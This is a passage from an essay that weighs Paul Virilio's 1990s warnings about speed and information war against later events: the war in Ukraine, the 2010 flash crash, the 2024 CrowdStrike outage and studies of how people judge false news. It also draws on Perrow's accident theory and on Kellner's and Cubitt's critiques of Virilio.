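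He also mentioned the American B-2 bomber that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs. The US government said the bombs had hit the intended coordinates but that these were for the wrong building, an explanation China rejected. By that account, the aircrew knew the target's location to within a few meters but didn't know it was an embassy. Virilio said French troops who later entered Kosovo had a similar problem because their leaders had planned a route over open fields and forgotten the landmines.

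### Ukraine and the fight for territory

These texts raise the question of whether control of information now replaces the fight for land. Stein quotes Air Force doctrine from 1997 that dominating information is as critical as occupying land "was in the past". Virilio was more careful by 2000. He told Armitage that sovereignty lay in the control of territory and no longer in the territory itself, which means that land is still what must be controlled.

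Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the hardest test so far, because both armies had satellites, networks and drones. The invasion began with an attack that fits the 1993 memorandum. About an hour before the troops crossed the border, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The damage spread to Germany, where operators lost remote contact with some 5,800 wind turbines. Yet Ukraine's commanders found other ways to communicate, and Russian tanks still had to drive toward Kyiv, where they failed to take the city.

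The later fighting in Ukraine supports Virilio on the logistics of perception. Small drones with live cameras let ordinary soldiers see and strike targets miles away. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defense think tank, estimated in February 2025 that such drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached their targets. Many of the drones began as civilian products, and Ukrainian units relied on Starlink, a commercial satellite service, so here the influence ran from civilian technology to the war.

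Knowledge did not supersede movement in the way the Pentagon had hoped. In Ukraine, each side could see almost anything that moved near the front, which made moving so dangerous that both dug in. In June 2025, Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calculated that Russian forces in the Kharkiv area had advanced an average of about 50 meters a day. Better information had brought back something like the siege, which Virilio had called outdated.

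The war's aim of taking land was also old. Overton treats Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence against the Tofflers' belief that information societies have no need to conquer land, and suggests that some leaders may want to do so anyway. A defender of the Tofflers could reply that Russia, with its oil, gas and heavy industry, is not the kind of society they meant, but then an information society may still have a neighbor that wants its land. In September 2022 Russia declared four Ukrainian regions its own while its army was still fighting for parts of them, and by the middle of 2025 it still did not hold all of the land.

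## Objections to Virilio's warnings and the record since 1995

Virilio blamed speed for the accident he expected. Eleven years before his essay, the American sociologist Charles Perrow had published an explanation of large accidents that gave speed only a small part. Networks have since failed often enough to compare the two explanations.

### Speed, or complexity and tight coupling

Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

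Perrow argued that accidents of this kind are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step sets off the next and the process is hard to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait. Perrow called the accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

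Virilio and Perrow both thought that the accident comes with the invention, but Perrow could explain why some inventions are worse than others. Perrow recommended giving up nuclear power while keeping and improving air travel and chemical plants. Speed matters in his account because a fast process leaves people less time to step in. Yet the operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to step in before anyone stopped the leak, and no computer network was involved.

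The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a better case for Virilio. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling that day, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

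High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The price of the contracts fell more than 5 percent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

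By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many trading firms had withdrawn, and a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of moments earlier. Most prices were back to normal by about three o'clock. Even in the worst twenty minutes, more than 98 percent of the shares traded within 10 percent of their earlier price.

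This is the feedback that Virilio feared, without the paper orders and shouted trades that had slowed the crash of 1987. But speed alone does not explain it. Earlier that year, when computers were just as fast, the same company had sold a similar number of contracts over more than five hours, using both human traders and a program that took account of price. On 6 May it used a rule that tied its sales to volume and ignored price, which is closer to what Perrow meant by tight coupling. The program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. The regulators' account is also disputed. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

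The damage spread much farther in the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside the operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer. That morning it sent customers a small update for Windows. According to the company's own analysis, published in August, the update required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Many computers then restarted, loaded the same update and crashed again.

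CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often could not download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand on each machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected, less than 1 percent of the total. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. By 29 July about 99 percent of the affected software was running again.

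The failure was worldwide within hours, but interactivity had little to do with it. One company sent the same file to everyone, much as a radio station broadcasts a program, and the fault did not spread from one computer to another. Macs with CrowdStrike's software kept working, though they were connected to the same networks at the same speed. The computers that crashed had a piece of software in common. Perrow would have recognized this as a "common-mode" failure, in which several parts of a system depend on one thing and fail with it.

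Speed did determine how many computers received the file before anyone noticed. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. After the flash crash, American regulators similarly introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. Both remedies add delay, so Virilio was right that lost time was part of the danger, though Perrow's account explains more of what happened.

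Neither the flash crash nor the CrowdStrike failure meets Virilio's definition of a generalized accident. In November 1997 he told Armitage that an event in one place might now "destroy everything" (Armitage 1999, *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond*). He counted that year's Asian financial crisis as "almost" such an accident. The flash crash had the feedback he described, but it was largely confined to American markets and ended within the hour. The CrowdStrike failure was worldwide, but it had no feedback and affected less than 1 percent of Windows computers. Virilio expected feedback and worldwide reach to occur together, but the best-documented failures so far have had one or the other.

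### People's hold on reality

Virilio's evidence for the other kind of accident, damage to the shared sense of reality, was thinner. Kellner, an American philosopher who writes about media, points out in *Virilio, War, and Technology* that some of it came from stories about astronauts. Virilio said that several had become disoriented in space and that some had gone mad after their return, and he expected cyberspace to disorient people in a similar way. Kellner thought these stories dramatized the strangeness of space travel without seriously examining its effects. Cyberspace also differs from space travel in that its users still feel gravity and are usually in familiar surroundings.

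In *Transport, Transmit, Translate* (2000), the media scholar Sean Cubitt objected to the idea of an original reality that technology could damage, and denied that there had ever been a "primordial experience" underneath the media. He also argued that an unmediated perception "can never be communicated", so only introspection could show that it had occurred. Describing how a glass looked before any medium intervened, for example, requires words or a picture, which are also media.

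Virilio had already given a partial answer. He told Armitage that reality "is never given, but is the outcome of a culture", and that each society replaces an older reality with its own. Nobody now knows what the world of the ancient Egyptians looked or sounded like to them. His warning therefore did not depend on a reality free of all media, but this view also makes his alarm harder to justify. If people have always moved from one made reality to another, he needed to explain why the latest move would be "the big accident" when the earlier ones were not. Speed might be the reason, but he did not make that argument to Armitage.

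Researchers can test the more modest question of whether people can still tell true news from false. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay combined 303 results from 67 experimental papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants typically read headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers had found to be false, and judged the accuracy of each.

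On average, participants rated the true news as more accurate than the false news by 1.12 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. People were also better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations, so they erred toward doubt. They were more skeptical of news that went against their politics, but Pfänder and Altay found no evidence that this made them worse at telling true from false.

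These results suggest that the day Virilio described to Wilson in 1994, when virtual reality would become more powerful than reality, has not come, since people who could no longer tell what was real could not do so well. But the experimenters asked participants to think about accuracy, which few people do while scrolling through a feed, and most of the headlines were about matters that fact-checkers had been able to settle. No comparable experiments exist from before the Internet, so the review cannot show whether people have become better or worse at judging accuracy.

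It also misses much of what Virilio meant by disinformation. In the essay, as Elon University quotes it, he described "some kind of choking of the senses", a loss of control over reason that was different from censorship. He worried about too much information arriving too fast, and a person could suffer from that and still judge headlines correctly one at a time. The participants' tendency to doubt true news might be a sign of such overload, though readers in 1950 may have been just as suspicious of their newspapers. The experiments did not test his idea that touching things at a distance would leave people unsure where "here" was.

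### What Virilio thought people could do

Kellner thought Virilio's work on war was valuable and a useful antidote to the people who promised a "computopia", but he called Virilio's later writing on information technology "shrilly technophobic and consistently hysterical". He objected that Virilio used ideas developed for weapons to judge every other technology. Kellner argued that Virilio had replaced the Marxist explanation of history by economics with a "military-technological determinism", in which technology meets the military need for speed and everyone else has to live with the result. Kellner saw technology as contested between governments and corporations on one side and citizens with their own projects on the other. He found no such struggle in Virilio, nor any account of how companies use technology for profit.

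Kellner objected especially to the religious language in a 1995 conversation between Virilio and the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler. Virilio spoke of a "caste of technology-monks" preparing a civilization unlike any that people remembered. He called their outlook "information monotheism" and accused them of "sins in technical fundamentalism". Kellner found Kittler more balanced, and doubted that Virilio's words suited technologies with mixed effects that people were still debating.

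Virilio had an argument for this language. He told Armitage that the new technologies were taking on three traditional attributes of God, "ubiquity, instantaneity and immediacy", and that people who knew nothing about religion would not recognize when they had started to worship them. That is a reasonable criticism of enthusiasts who trust technology to solve everything. Kellner's objection still holds for "sin", because using that word condemns people before anyone has shown what harm they did.

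Kellner was less fair to Virilio on capital and democracy. In the essay, as Elon University quotes it, Virilio wrote that the new technologies would further democracy "if, and only if" people opposed, from the beginning, the "caricature of global society" that multinational corporations were preparing. So he blamed companies as well as armies, and allowed that networks might help democracy. He also told Armitage that he did not criticize the Internet as such, but hated the monopolies of Microsoft and Time Warner, and that he was an Apple fan. Kellner was gentler on the industry. In the same journal issue as that interview, he described a new "Microsoft capitalism" as softer and more ecological than the military kind, though he too warned of monopoly.

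But disliking a monopoly does not explain how it makes money or keeps its power. When Virilio turned to economics in the essay, he compared virtual technologies to illegal drugs and asked whether rich countries were promoting the technologies to turn the tables on poor countries that lived off the drug trade. He then warned of a "cybercult" hovering over everyone's heads. He gave no evidence for any of this in the passage that Elon University quotes.

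Virilio explained his attitude best to Der Derian, when he said that people must become atheists of technology. He said this was "not simply anti-technology" and called himself an "amateur" of technology, a word that in French can also mean a lover of something. His favorite image was Jacob wrestling with the angel in Genesis. In Virilio's reading, Jacob believes in God but has to fight God's angel to remain free. Virilio concluded that people must both obey and resist. His position is not technophobic, but it gives little guidance to anyone deciding which networks to build or who should own them.

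Virilio was less balanced about particular machines. When Armitage reminded him that some people need a pacemaker to stay alive, Virilio replied that promoters always use such benefits to bring in dubious measures, and that one day they would force the technology on people who did not want it. In another extract from the essay at Elon University, he wrote that the gains from electronic communication would be worthless unless people also accounted for what they lost. This is sensible advice, but he described losses at length and said very little about gains.

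Kellner was right that Virilio neglected the democratic uses of new technology, even if he had allowed for them in principle. In December 1996 the Serbian government took the independent radio station B92 off the air during protests against election fraud. The station sent its programs out over the Internet instead, foreign broadcasters relayed them, and within days the government let it back on the air. Virilio did not mention the case when he spoke with Armitage a year later, though he might have been expected to, since he had said that television started the war in Yugoslavia.

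When Armitage asked, on behalf of his students, what they should do about all this in everyday life, Virilio described his own political and charitable work. He had campaigned against the atomic bomb and joined the revolt of May 1968, but he was now "a disappointed man of the left" who thought political movements lagged far behind technology. For fifteen years he had belonged to private associations, most of them Christian, that worked with homeless people, and he had spent three years on a state committee on housing for the poor. Kellner's picture of futile lament does not fit this life, but Virilio's account of it offers students no guidance on what to do about computer networks.

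In the same interview he called his view of technology "catastrophic, not catastrophist". He explained that he had lived through total war, so he probably meant that catastrophe had shaped his outlook and that he was not simply a prophet of doom. Yet he immediately forecast an accident that would end modernity. If that accident is inevitable, there is little point in opposing the corporations.

Cubitt later defended Virilio against the charge of technological determinism, but his defense does not remove this difficulty. In *Virilio and Total Thought*, he calls Virilio an "epistemological determinist". On this reading, power comes from a way of knowing, the habit of treating people's behavior as numbers to calculate and predict, and the machines put that habit into practice. This is still determinism, and it describes Virilio's late books, from which Cubitt takes most of his examples, better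 than the mid-1990s texts, where Virilio keeps returning to the speed of light. Cubitt concedes that Virilio made the media too powerful and left no room for internal contradictions, and says that readers have to supply these themselves.

Morrow and Shields (2019), in *Paul Virilio: Clinical Theory*, offer a more hopeful reading. They compare Virilio to a doctor who studies an accident as a symptom of a wider problem. People who accept his diagnosis can then take responsibility and choose what to do instead of waiting for the next accident. But they also say that Virilio saw the future as "profoundly determined", an idea they trace to Christian beliefs about the end of the world. This weakens the hopeful reading, because a diagnosis is of limited use if people can't change what happens next.

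Morrow and Shields's example of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault shows how loose this kind of diagnosis can be. The vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, stores copies of seeds from collections around the world. In 2015, scientists who had left Aleppo because of the Syrian civil war withdrew their seeds to start again elsewhere. Morrow and Shields treat the withdrawal as proof that catastrophe was built into the vault. But the vault exists so that people can recover seeds after a disaster, and in this case it worked.

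Investigators of the flash crash and the CrowdStrike failure also treated an accident as a symptom. In the flash crash they found a selling rule that ignored price, and regulators then changed how markets pause. In the CrowdStrike failure they found a missing input, and the company changed how it releases updates. Virilio never examined a network failure in that much detail. In these texts he gave people a reason to resist and named some of the companies to resist, but Kellner was right that he offered no politics of technology.
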